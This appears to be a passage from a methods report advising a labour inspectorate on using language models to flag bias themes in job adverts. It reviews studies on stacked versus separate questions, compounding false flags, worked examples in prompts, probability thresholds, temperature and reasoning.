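Langner and colleagues compared asking separate questions with asking for a single structured answer on 10,000 Polish texts, including news, product reviews and social media posts. The 24 labels were mostly emotions and other reactions a text might evoke, such as "sad", "ironic" or "offensive". The researchers trained small models on these labels and tested them both ways. They also trained Gemma3-1B with one label left out, tested it on that label, and repeated this for every label. They then tested Gemma3-1B without any of this training.

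| Model and labels | Stacked: macro F1 / micro F1 | Separate: macro F1 / micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-8B, trained labels | 0.812 / 0.897 | 0.801 / 0.898 |
| Gemma3-1B, trained labels | 0.712 / 0.846 | 0.722 / 0.866 |
| Gemma3-1B, label left out of training | 0.299 / 0.340 | 0.286 / 0.178 |
| Gemma3-1B, no training | 0.250 / 0.300 | 0.363 / 0.445 |

For labels the models had trained on, the method hardly mattered overall. Differences on single labels were larger, but in no consistent direction. On "offensive", one of the labels closest to a bias theme, PLLuM-8B scored 0.855 stacked and 0.808 separately, while Gemma scored 0.834 stacked and 0.853 separately.

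Separate questions did clearly better in the last row, which is the most relevant to someone prompting a model about a new theme. The researchers attribute this to errors in producing the structured answer. A model with a billion parameters is prone to such errors, so the advantage may not hold for a larger one. The advantage also disappeared once Gemma had trained on the other labels, and the micro F1 of separate questions fell to about half that of the stacked prompt.

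The reference labels are another problem. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, produced them by answering a stacked prompt three times for each text, and the researchers took the majority answer. The F1 scores therefore measure how well each method reproduces the output of a stacked prompt, so they may favour stacking. Two people checked the labels on only 200 texts, mostly by correcting answers they could already see.

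### Tweets about content moderation

Pipal and colleagues used 3,962 tweets about how platforms moderate content, which trained research assistants had labelled. The four tasks were to decide whether a tweet was relevant, whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, what stance it took on a US law on platforms' liability, and what its topic was. Eight models made about 960,000 classifications across 376 set-ups.

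The stacked prompts asked 4, 10 or 25 questions. Only the original four counted towards accuracy, and the others, on matters such as sarcasm, were included to add to the model's workload. Compared with asking one question per prompt, asking four or ten changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points for seven of the eight models, and asking 25 lowered it by 1.6 to 6.1 points. The eighth, GPT-5-nano, a very small model, lost 15.5 points with 25 questions.

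A prompt with 25 questions is also longer, so the researchers wrote a control prompt of the same length that asked only the four original questions and filled the rest with background on content moderation. All the models did about as well with it as with the short four-question prompt. The loss therefore came from answering many questions at once. This agrees with Çelebi and Penczynski's finding that irrelevant text in the instructions did not affect GPT 5.4.

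The result for ten questions may understate the loss from stacking, for two reasons. The stacked prompts contained 28 worked examples, while the single-question prompts had between 4 and 12, and the extra examples may have made up for some of the loss. The researchers also measured accuracy, which can hide a loss of precision when bias is rare. If the classifier in the earlier example of 1,000 job adverts lost two points of accuracy, all through new false flags, it would raise 65 false flags instead of 45, and its precision would drop from 67% to 58%.

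Pipal and colleagues estimate that labelling 100,000 tweets on four questions with a mid-priced model costs about $337 with one question and one tweet per prompt, and under $50 with all four questions and 25 tweets per prompt. Stacking the questions accounts for only some of the savings. It reduces the number of calls from 400,000 to 100,000, and grouping the tweets reduces it further to 4,000.

### Evidence closer to bias

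Neither study tested bias themes. No published experiment seems to have asked about the same bias themes both separately and together, and scored both sets of answers against human labels. The closest is the study by Reiter and colleagues, who asked seven models whether 3,000 tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They asked the two questions in separate calls or in one call, and varied which came first. The table shows the estimated share of tweets that each model flagged as hate speech when the questions were asked separately, and the change in percentage points when they were asked in one call.

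| Model | Separate | Stacked, offensive language first | Stacked, hate speech first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4% | −5.5 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.2% | +11.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 34.0% | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | −1.4 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.5% | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| Llama 4 | 34.9% | +7.5 | +3.8 |

Adding one related question can change how many texts a model flags. Mistral Large 3 flagged about 50% more tweets as hate speech when it had to decide about offensive language first, but hardly any more when the hate speech question came first. Having just called a tweet offensive seems to have made the model more likely to call it hateful. Other models flagged fewer tweets, and the number barely changed for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the seven.

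The study does not show which arrangement was more accurate, because it does not score the two separately against human labels. The arrangement also affected the human labels themselves. When annotators judged both things together, the share of tweets they called offensive was about 6 percentage points lower, while the models' share was 2.7 points higher on average. An inspectorate that collects reference labels for ten themes can therefore expect the annotators' answers to depend partly on whether they judge the themes together.

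An older comparison, on mental health, does report separate scores. Hassan, Hanafy and Fouda (2024), in *Automated Multi-Label Annotation for Mental Health Illnesses Using Large Language Models*, asked five models whether the writers of Reddit posts showed signs of depression and of stress. They concluded that separate questions worked better than either of two stacked prompts. On overall F1, separate questions did at least as well for four of the five models. But three of the five gave a smaller share of wrong answers with one of the stacked prompts.

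The two measures differ because F1 ignores correct "no" answers, and some models answered yes too often when asked about each theme separately. Mistral NeMo flagged 96% of the depressed writers when asked about depression alone, but only 32% of its flags were right. With one stacked prompt, which made it choose among "Depressed", "Stressed", "Depressed and Stressed" and "Normal", it flagged only 34% of them, but 65% of its flags were right. Listing every combination would be impractical for many themes, since ten themes have 1,024 possible combinations.

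*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer lists. Each of its 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot came with a list of safety rules, and the model had to identify which ones the conversation broke. Discrimination was one of ten subject areas. In the easiest version, each conversation had about 16 rules, and none depended on another.

GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of conversations when all the rules were in one prompt, but in only 47.8% when each prompt contained one rule. Two smaller OpenAI models built to apply written policies did better with one rule at a time, improving from 38.6% to 46.5% and from 36.8% to 37.5%. Perhaps a strong model judges a rule better when neighbouring rules in the prompt clarify its limits. Refusals may also explain part of GPT-5.5's difference, since the scores exclude them and they were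 more common with the full list.

For rules with exceptions, GPT-5.5 did much better when given one rule at a time, scoring 51.5% against 35.3%. That comparison was less fair, because the researchers had already picked out the context relevant to each rule.

On this evidence, separate questions are safer for a small model, and a strong model can probably handle around ten themes in one prompt. Separate prompts are still easier to revise and test one at a time, which matters most while the inspectorate is drafting its questions. If it later combines them to save money, it should measure the errors again with the combined prompt.

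### How false flags add up across themes

Whichever method the inspectorate uses, every extra theme is another chance to flag an unbiased text. Suppose that each of the ten questions has a false positive rate of 5% and that errors on one theme make errors on another neither more nor less likely. An advert with none of the ten biases escapes a false flag on one theme with probability 0.95, and on all ten with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times. So

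P(at least one false flag) = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40

and two in five unbiased adverts get at least one false flag. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of themes.

| Themes | 5% false positive rate each | 1% false positive rate each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 25 | 72% | 22% |

The inspectorate would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% on each of ten themes to keep the chance of any false flag at 5%.

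The more policies a prompt covers, the harder it is for a model to get every answer right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a model as right on a text only if it matches the reference labels for every policy in the prompt. By this measure, the best model was right on 52.2% of texts and GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%. A model can score this low even if it is usually right about each policy.

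However, errors on different themes may not be independent. An advert that quotes several stereotypes to reject them could get false flags on several themes. Such correlation changes how false flags are spread across adverts, but the average stays at 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per unbiased advert. If all ten questions gave false flags on exactly the same adverts, only 5% of unbiased adverts would be flagged, but each of those would have ten flags. If no two questions gave a false flag on the same advert, 50% would have one.

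Real classifiers' errors probably fall between independence and complete overlap. Suppose 2% of unbiased adverts get false flags on all ten themes, the remaining errors are independent, and each theme's overall false positive rate is still 5%. Then about 28% of unbiased adverts get at least one false flag.

Two studies give some evidence of how strongly a model's errors are correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo effects when models scored several traits of the same essay, and found a mean leftover correlation of 0.26 between traits. It also warns that such figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. The errors in Zhang and colleagues' results look closer to independent. Their published scores imply that GPT-5.5, given the full list of independent rules, misjudged a little under 4% of them. If errors at that rate were independent, the model would judge every rule correctly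 in roughly 53–56% of conversations, and it did so in 54.0%. Bias themes such as age and family status may overlap more than those rules did.

This matters most when someone treats an advert as suspicious if any of the ten themes is flagged. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 adverts, 900 show none of the biases and 100 show exactly one. Each question catches 90% of the adverts that show its bias and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and the errors are independent. About 361 of the 900 unbiased adverts get at least one flag, as do 94 of the 100 biased ones. The precision of "any theme flagged" is therefore about 21%, compared with 67% for the single question about age, which had the same error rates and prevalence.

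The share of biased adverts that get a flag is also misleading. It is higher than the 90% rate for each question only because about four of the 94 adverts are flagged solely for a bias they do not show. An inspector who looks only for the flagged bias would find nothing in those four.

The staff might instead require flags on two themes before opening an advert. This would cut the false positive rate from 40% to about 9%, but it would catch only about a third of the adverts that show a single bias.

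"Any theme flagged" is in effect another classifier, and the inspectorate has to measure its error rates directly because the ten separate rates do not show how far the errors overlap. The staff need a sample of adverts with reference labels on all ten themes, so that they can count how many unbiased adverts still get a flag. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) similarly scores models separately on whether a text is biased at all and on which groups the bias targets.

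## Worked examples in the prompt

Besides describing a theme, the labour inspectorate can show the model a few adverts with their correct answers. The prompt might contain an advert for a warehouse job followed by "No", an advert for someone with "youthful energy" followed by "Yes", and then the new advert with the answer left blank. Worked examples can greatly change which texts a classifier flags, but they don't always improve its answers.

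### What examples can convey

Worked examples are text in the prompt. They do not change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, as training would. The model computes its scores for "yes" and "no" from the whole prompt, so the examples alter both scores for the new advert. The effect disappears if the staff leave the examples out of the next prompt.

Examples can show the model the format of the answer, such as one word with no explanation. They can also suggest how often to say yes, so if five of six examples have the answer "Yes", the model may flag more adverts of every kind. A pair of similar adverts with different answers can show where the boundary lies. Examples can also show what the theme means when its name does not make this clear, as with the LOBSTER rule about a paper's stated scope.

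The effect on errors depends on which of these the examples have changed. A model that has only become more likely to answer yes misses fewer biased texts but wrongly flags more unbiased ones. If the examples have improved its understanding of the boundary or the meaning, both kinds of error can fall.

### The question-and-answer format of 2021

In *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases*, Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues (2021) gave a model 32 examples for each social media post it had to classify. Each example had a post, a definition phrased as a question, and a yes or no answer, labelled "Post", "Question" and "Answer". The new post came last, without its answer. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" and took the higher one, so badly formatted replies were impossible.

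For each new post, a program searched about 35,000 labelled posts and chose as examples the 16 "yes" posts and 16 "no" posts with the most similar wording. The researchers wanted the model to see similar language in both biased and unbiased contexts. They compared this method with choosing 32 posts at random and with choosing 16 of each kind at random. The table shows F1 for their largest model, with 530 billion parameters.

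| Question | Share of "yes" posts | 32 random | 16 + 16 random | 16 + 16 most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive? | 57.8% | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| Intentional insult? | 53.1% | 0.752 | 0.784 | 0.798 |
| Offensive to a group? | 41.1% | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.737 |
| Lewd? | 9.6% | 0.075 | 0.327 | 0.411 |

Balancing yes and no examples made the most difference for lewd posts, the rarest category. If lewd posts were as rare in the labelled collection as in the test set, 32 random examples would include only about three of them. With examples like these, the model hardly ever answered yes. Choosing examples worded like the post being classified helped too, but less, and its advantage over balanced random examples was larger in the two smaller models.

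The researchers also tested prompts whose examples had wrong answers. For intentional insults, F1 fell from 0.798 to 0.652 when half the answers were wrong and to 0.418 when all were, so the model was using the examples' answers as well as their texts. Removing the definition lowered F1 less, to 0.734.

These models had no special training in following instructions, so they probably depended on examples more than current ones do.

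### Six examples and 3,643 clinical notes

Xavier and colleagues measured how a few examples in the prompt affected each kind of error. Human annotators had labelled 1,783 of their 3,643 notes as stigmatizing and the other 1,860 as not. The prompt asked for an "S" if the text contained stigmatizing language and an "N" if not, without defining the term. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (3B) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (8B), each at three temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable answer.

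In half the runs, the prompt also contained six examples. The notes were in random order, and each prompt used the three stigmatizing notes and the three other notes closest before the current one, so the examples changed from note to note.

| Model, temperature | True positive rate: without → with examples | True negative rate: without → with examples | Sum of the rates minus one: without → with examples |
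|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 0.25 | 15.2% → 94.1% | 98.3% → 47.4% | 0.135 → 0.415 |
| 8B, 0.5 | 17.7% → 93.5% | 97.8% → 47.8% | 0.155 → 0.413 |
| 8B, 0.75 | 18.2% → 90.8% | 97.4% → 47.8% | 0.156 → 0.386 |
| 3B, 0.25 | 2.0% → 28.9% | 99.7% → 94.2% | 0.017 → 0.231 |
| 3B, 0.5 | 3.1% → 34.8% | 99.3% → 92.4% | 0.024 → 0.272 |
| 3B, 0.75 | 4.0% → 38.2% | 99.0% → 91.0% | 0.030 → 0.292 |

At temperature 0.25, the 8B model flagged 8% of all notes without examples and 73% with them, when the correct share was 49%. The examples moved its threshold for answering yes much too far. The 3B model still flagged too few notes with the same kind of examples, so giving three examples of each kind did not make either model answer yes half the time.

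The last column of the table, Youden's index, roughly indicates whether the models also got better at telling the notes apart. A classifier that flags notes at random scores zero however many it flags, because any gain in one rate comes with an equal loss in the other. The index tripled for the 8B model at temperature 0.25.

However, moving the threshold can also raise the index if the old threshold was far too strict. Suppose that the model's scores for stigmatizing notes and for other notes follow two bell curves of equal width. The rates without examples imply that the centres of the curves are 1.09 standard deviations apart, and the rates with examples imply 1.50. If only the threshold had moved, far enough to produce the same number of false flags, the model would have caught about 88% of the stigmatizing notes instead of 94%. On this estimate, the examples improved the model's ability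 to tell the two kinds of note apart, but most of the rise from 15% to 94% came from a lower threshold for answering yes.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common stigmatizing notes are. If 10% of a hospital's notes were stigmatizing, these rates would give the 8B model a precision of about 50% without examples and 17% with them. With examples, it would find nearly all the stigmatizing notes, but five out of six flags would be wrong.

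Changing the examples from note to note keeps the results from depending on one lucky or unlucky set. The main limitation is that both models are small. A stronger model given a proper definition might have flagged more notes to begin with.

### Balance and order

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied the balance of answers among the four examples in a prompt. The task was unrelated to bias. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether machine-written answers to questions about videos matched the correct ones, and kept the answers being judged the same.

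| "Yes" answers among the four examples | Accepted, first collection | Accepted, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two different sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

A surplus of yes examples made the model say yes far too often, while an equal surplus of no examples had almost no effect. The researchers think this model already leans towards yes, so the yes examples reinforced that tendency and the no examples only offset it. However, they tested only one set with three yes answers, and it also contained a different mix of questions.

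The results for lewd posts in the 2021 study suggest that a surplus of "No" examples can matter as well, at least when it is more extreme. Perhaps nine in ten of the examples for those posts had the answer "No". Anyone who draws examples at random from texts in which bias is rare risks a similar imbalance.

Order can have a similar effect. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes majority label bias, a preference for the most frequent answer among the examples, from recency label bias, a preference for the answers that come last. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, grouped examples with the same answer at the start or end of the prompt. Accuracy was lower than with a mixed order, and the false positive rate changed markedly depending on whether the examples nearest the new text were illicit or harmless.

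The inspectorate can avoid the worst of this by using equal numbers of yes and no examples in mixed order. It can also rerun the prompt with the examples in reverse order and count how many flags change.

### Examples compared with definitions

Examples and definitions can partly substitute for each other. Chen and colleagues tested both on their hospital sentences. One prompt only asked whether a sentence conveyed stigmatization. Another listed five features of stigmatizing language, such as doubting a patient's account, and pointed out the suspicious word in the sentence. They tried each prompt with no examples and with 8, 16 or 32, half of them stigmatizing. They chose the examples at random and averaged the results over five draws. The table gives the mean F1 of five small models.

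| Prompt | No examples | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.813 |
| Features listed and word pointed out | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.861 | 0.884 |

The fuller prompt without examples beat the bare question with 32 examples. The bare question did remarkably badly, given that 64.4% of the sentences were stigmatizing and flagging every sentence would score about 0.78. Examples still helped the fuller prompt, so adding examples and using a fuller prompt were not interchangeable.

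Gemma-2 scored best without examples, and Llama-3 scored best with 32. Llama-3's own score rose from 0.845 to 0.901, which closed about two thirds of its gap to the trained classifier. Judging from the published comparisons, its precision rose from 0.822 to about 0.864 and its recall from 0.869 to about 0.943. Unlike in the clinical notes, examples reduced both false positives and false negatives. One likely reason is that the model was already flagging about the right number of sentences.

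When examples and definitions disagree, a model may follow the examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* with three collections of political texts: reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. They first used a prompt with definitions but no examples, and shuffled the definitions so that each category name had the wrong one. A model that followed the definitions would have changed its answers to match. Mistral 7B, a small model, did so for only 11% of the protest reports, and for 56% it gave the answer that had been correct before the shuffle. Results for the other collections were similarly poor. The written definitions evidently did not override the meanings the model already associated with the category names.

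Models do not always ignore the definitions they are given. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) warn in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* that models will confidently apply incorrect ones.

Mishra and colleagues then added examples to the prompt and swapped the answers for two categories, leaving the definitions unchanged. In the reports of violence, the categories were "assassination" and "terrorism". Llama 3.3 70B moved 79% of the reports it had previously put in one of these categories to the other. The effect was weaker for protests (20%) and party platforms (9%).

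The reverse experiment gives the most useful result for someone revising a prompt. The researchers swapped the two definitions but left the old examples in place. Scored against the new definitions, Llama's F1 on the violence reports was 0.392. It rose to 0.793 when they relabelled the examples to match.

So if the inspectorate decides that "a young company" is acceptable, it should check whether any example containing that phrase still has the answer "Yes". Mishra and colleagues swapped every example of the two categories, so they did not test how much harm one outdated example does. But checking a handful of examples takes a few minutes.

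### Similar, random or hand-picked examples

Mishra and colleagues also compared ways of choosing examples. The table shows F1 for Llama 3.3 70B with definitions in the prompt. F1 is averaged over the categories, with more weight given to common ones.

| Examples | Party platforms | Protests | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Most similar texts | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
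| Random | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.732 |
| Random, balanced across categories | 0.481 | 0.646 | 0.703 |

Similar examples helped considerably in two collections, and random ones did little or nothing. But much of the benefit may have depended little on the language model. A simple vote, which gave each text the most common answer among its similar examples without using a language model, achieved 75% of Mistral's improvement on party platforms and 93% on political violence. On average, about three quarters of the examples chosen for a violence report had the same answer, so a model could do well by copying that answer.

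Copying the answers of similar examples works when similar texts usually have the same answer. For a bias classifier, the hard cases are often texts with nearly the same words but different answers, such as an ageist slogan and an advert that quotes the slogan to reject it. Prabhumoye and colleagues take equal numbers of similar "yes" and "no" texts, so the model has no majority to copy. But results were usually worse when Mishra and colleagues balanced similar examples across categories, perhaps because there were up to 49 categories and many of the examples were irrelevant. This should be less of a problem for a yes/no question, which has only two categories.

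Examples that closely resemble the text being classified can also inflate test scores. When the researchers excluded examples from the same party platform as the sentence being classified, Mistral's F1 fell from 0.551 to 0.483. Job adverts have the same problem because employers reuse their own text. If the examples include an advert from the same firm, the test may not show how well the classifier will work on adverts from new firms.

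In other studies, random examples did better. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a system for finding subjective sentences, a task related to detecting biased writing. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.76 with random examples, 0.70 with similar ones and 0.75 with deliberately dissimilar ones. Compared with random examples, similar ones lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.52 but hardly changed recall. Dissimilar ones raised recall from 0.60 to 0.73 but also lowered precision.

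*Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) compares five hand-picked examples with five random ones for detecting biased sentences. In most cases the models did better with the random ones. But the predictions were very sensitive to which examples were used, so the difference may be due more to those two sets than to choosing by hand.

Results depend partly on which example happens to be drawn. Ahmad and colleagues drew five examples and used each on its own. On one collection, the share of answers judged correct ranged from 53% to 71% across the five, although the model that wrote the answers was also given the example. Anyone comparing two ways of choosing examples therefore needs several draws of each.

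### Near misses and the number of examples

An obvious example, such as an advert stating that nobody over 40 can learn to code, gives a capable model little new information. Borderline examples should be more useful. The staff could pair the advert for someone to "keep up with our young team", answered "Yes", with one from "a young company", answered "No". This would show how far the exclusion for present staff extends, which is hard to explain in a sentence.

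*UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge if a chatbot's answer respects human rights, includes four examples in its prompt: a clear and a borderline acceptable answer, and a clear and a borderline unacceptable one. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok improved only slightly. Fanar, which had been too lenient, caught many more unacceptable answers with the examples in the prompt. The researchers conclude that the examples mostly changed how strict the models were and did less to improve their detection. They did not test clear examples alone, so their results don't show what the borderline ones contributed.

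Near misses are also risky because annotators are most likely to disagree on them, and a wrong answer in the prompt affects how the model judges every text. The staff should probably use only near misses whose answers they have discussed and agreed on.

A few examples can bring most of the improvement when they are similar to the text being classified. With Mistral on the violence reports, F1 was 0.548 without examples, 0.744 with three and 0.774 with twenty. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that performance on one of their questions levelled off at 32 to 48 examples. Performance improves more slowly with random examples. On the hospital sentences, going from 16 to 32 brought a larger gain than the first eight had. The pool from which examples are chosen can also be small. When Prabhumoye and colleagues cut theirs from 35,000 posts to 100, their largest model's average F1 fell only from 0.692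 to 0.667.

### When examples are worth their cost

Worked examples may help only with texts similar to the examples. Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*, used GPT-4 to find unfair material in machine-written texts for an English test. A text was unfair if it could upset test takers or required knowledge unrelated to English, such as recognising the name of a Taylor Swift tour. The researchers added examples of fair and unfair texts to the prompt, with a short reason for each. They tested the prompts on 48 texts of the same types as the examples and on 66 texts of two other types. The table gives F1 scores without examples and with three examples.

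| Prompt | Same types of text | Other types of text |
|---|---|---|
| Short general instruction | 0.08 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.13 |
| Summary of the organisation's guidelines | 0.31 → 0.68 | 0.35 → 0.21 |
| Rules based on texts previously found unfair | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.47 → 0.50 |

Examples made up for much of what the weaker prompts left out on familiar types, but they made the guideline-based prompt worse on other types. With the third prompt, they raised F1 slightly on those other types, but GPT-4 found only five of the 15 unfair texts instead of seven. It raised no false flags with the examples, whereas about half its flags had been wrong without them. The examples seem to have narrowed what the model looked for. The exact figures mean little with so few unfair texts, but testing only on familiar types would not have revealed the problem.

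Examples can also worsen the results of a model that does well without them. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, compared six open models on four tasks with political texts, using the examples from the human annotators' instructions. With the examples, DeepSeek R1 gained about 0.05 in average F1, and it improved from 0.39 to 0.68 on a task about how far away speakers make climate change seem. But GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two best models without examples, lost about 0.04 and 0.03. Luck in the test without examples may explain part of this pattern. Strong models can also gain from examples, as GPT 5.4 did with those from the codebooks in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments.

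Longer prompts also take more computation. Six example adverts of 1,000 tokens each add 6,000 tokens to a prompt. With prefix caching, the model has to process them only once if they come first and are the same for every advert, but if a program picks similar examples for each new advert, the model has to process 6,000 additional tokens every time. Fixed examples also add processing when each theme has its own set. Since the examples come before the advert, the model can't reuse its work on the advert when the theme changes. Ten questions about one advert would then require processing about 10,500 tokens instead of 1,700, even if the examples were already cached.

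McLaren and colleagues recommend trying the prompt without examples first and adding them only if the results are unsatisfactory. This seems right for most bias themes. Examples are a poor substitute for a written definition of the theme. They are most likely to be worth adding when the model flags far too few or too many texts, or when it keeps getting one kind of borderline case wrong after the staff have improved the definition.

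A higher F1 alone does not justify keeping the worked examples. With examples, the 8B Llama model's accuracy on clinical notes rose from 57.6% to 70.2%, but it also began to flag more than half of the harmless notes. The inspectorate should compare false positives and false negatives with and without the examples, using development adverts that include some from employers and trades the examples do not cover.

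## The yes/no answer: thresholds, wording and repeated runs

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% for one job advert, 49% for another and 99% for a third. If it always prints the more probable answer, it flags the first and third adverts but not the second, although the first two have nearly the same probability. Someone who sees only the printed answers can't tell which decisions were close.

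### Moving the cut

A user who can read the probabilities can put the cut somewhere other than 50%. In terms of the model's scores for the two answers, a cut at probability t means flagging an advert when

s(yes) − s(no) > log(t / (1 − t))

At a 95% threshold, for example, the score for "yes" must exceed the score for "no" by about 2.9. The table gives invented results for 1,000 adverts, of which 100 are biased. The 50% row shows the classifier from the earlier example.

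| Flag if P(yes) is above | Biased adverts flagged | Biased adverts missed | Unbiased adverts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97 | 3 | 135 | 42% |
| 50% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 67% |
| 80% | 75 | 25 | 18 | 81% |
| 95% | 50 | 50 | 4 | 93% |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% flags seven more biased adverts but also adds 90 false flags. That may be worthwhile if inspectors can dismiss a false flag in seconds, but not if each one starts an investigation.

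The model's probability can overstate the chance that an advert is biased. In this example, 39 adverts score between 80% and 95%, but only 25 of them (64%) are biased. The staff therefore have to choose the threshold by testing several on labelled adverts. Testing a strict threshold takes many labelled adverts, because with only 100 unbiased ones, a false positive rate of 1% comes from a single wrongly flagged advert.

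### When the probabilities are unavailable

Some hosted models return only text. The staff can then ask the same question several times at a temperature above zero and count the yes answers. The temperature affects what the count means, because the model divides its scores by the temperature T before it picks an answer. For a one-word answer,

odds of yes at temperature T = (odds of yes at temperature 1)^(1/T)

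If P(yes) is 80% at temperature 1, the odds are 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 16 to 1, or 94%, and at 0.25 they become 256 to 1, or 99.6%. A low temperature therefore makes a doubtful answer look consistent. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 because at zero a label can recur even if the text only weakly supports it. Counting yes answers over repeated runs also gives only an imprecise estimate of P(yes). A model with a P(yes) of 95% will answer yes in all ten runs about 60% of the time, so ten runs can't distinguish 95% from 99%.

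Another option is to ask for a score and set a threshold. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports that scoring stereotypes and applying a threshold worked better than a yes/no label. The false positive rate was still high, partly because the system had trouble with negated stereotypes.

The rating scale can shift the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences and compared the results with human annotators' ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, after conversion to a 1–7 scale. The researchers suspect that the models treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Scales of 0–1 and 0–100 produced smaller errors.

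A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for a very strict threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models on detecting unsafe text and set the threshold to flag only 1% of safe texts. QwQ-32B, answering directly, caught 30.6% of unsafe texts when scored by its answer probabilities, but 10.0% when scored by the confidence it stated from 0 to 100. Stated confidence comes in coarse steps, so many texts get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

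The staff could also allow the answer "unclear" and send those adverts to a person, but the model may use it for clearly biased adverts too. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label tweets about abortion as "against", "favor" or "none". Human annotators had labelled 67.5% "against", but the models gave that label to only 27.9–43.9% and used "none" too often. "None" means that a tweet takes no position, which differs from being unclear, but models might overuse "unclear" in the same way. The staff should check how many biased adverts get that label.

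### Answering at once or after reasoning

A model can also write out its reasoning before giving the label. This might help with a rule that has several steps, such as the LOBSTER rule about a paper's scope.

In the experiments by Chegini and colleagues, reasoning generally raised accuracy at the usual 50% threshold but made strict thresholds less useful. At the 50% threshold, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to detect unsafe text, caught 76.9% of unsafe texts after reasoning and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold raised to limit false positives to 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts after reasoning and 40.0% when it answered directly.

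This happened because reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0% or 100%, even when the answer was wrong. In one case, the model's probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Once correct and incorrect flags both have probabilities near 100%, raising the threshold removes both. One exception was a task in which QwQ-32B had to spot answers to Covid questions that the sources did not support. At the same 1% limit, it caught 70.6% of them with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the probabilities with and without reasoning raised this to 79.2%.

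Reasoning does not reliably improve the printed label either. McLaren and colleagues found that it helped with some combinations of model and political text and hurt with others. In Kotte's study, it reduced the share of hateful tweets that one model missed from 31.6% to 20.2%, but slightly increased the share for the other two. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had newer models judge whether answers to difficult questions were correct, and found that lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low did not affect accuracy. However, the models could see the correct answer and were right 96.5% of the time, so more reasoning could not have helped much.

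An explanation requested after the label comes too late to change it, and the model may even contradict its own flag there.

### A pull towards agreement

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that models often approved feedback they should have rejected. The researchers had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Measured against human labels, most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. This had little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

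It is hard to predict from this how a bias classifier will err. A model that tends to approve of adverts would answer no to "Is this biased?" too often and miss biased ones, while a model that tends to agree with what the question suggests would answer yes too often and flag unbiased ones.

Kotte tested questions closer to bias, asking the three small models whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language.

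| Model | Hate speech: missed / wrongly flagged | Offensive language: missed / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% / 23.9% | 72.9% / 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% / 60.4% | 31.2% / 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% / 53.3% | 26.3% / 18.1% |

The direction of the errors depended on the model and the theme. Mistral and Qwen2.5 flagged more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech, but on offensive language their miss rates were higher than their false positive rates. Kotte also tried adding a reminder about safety and fairness, and telling the model it was a labelling function and not an assistant. Neither change corrected the errors consistently.

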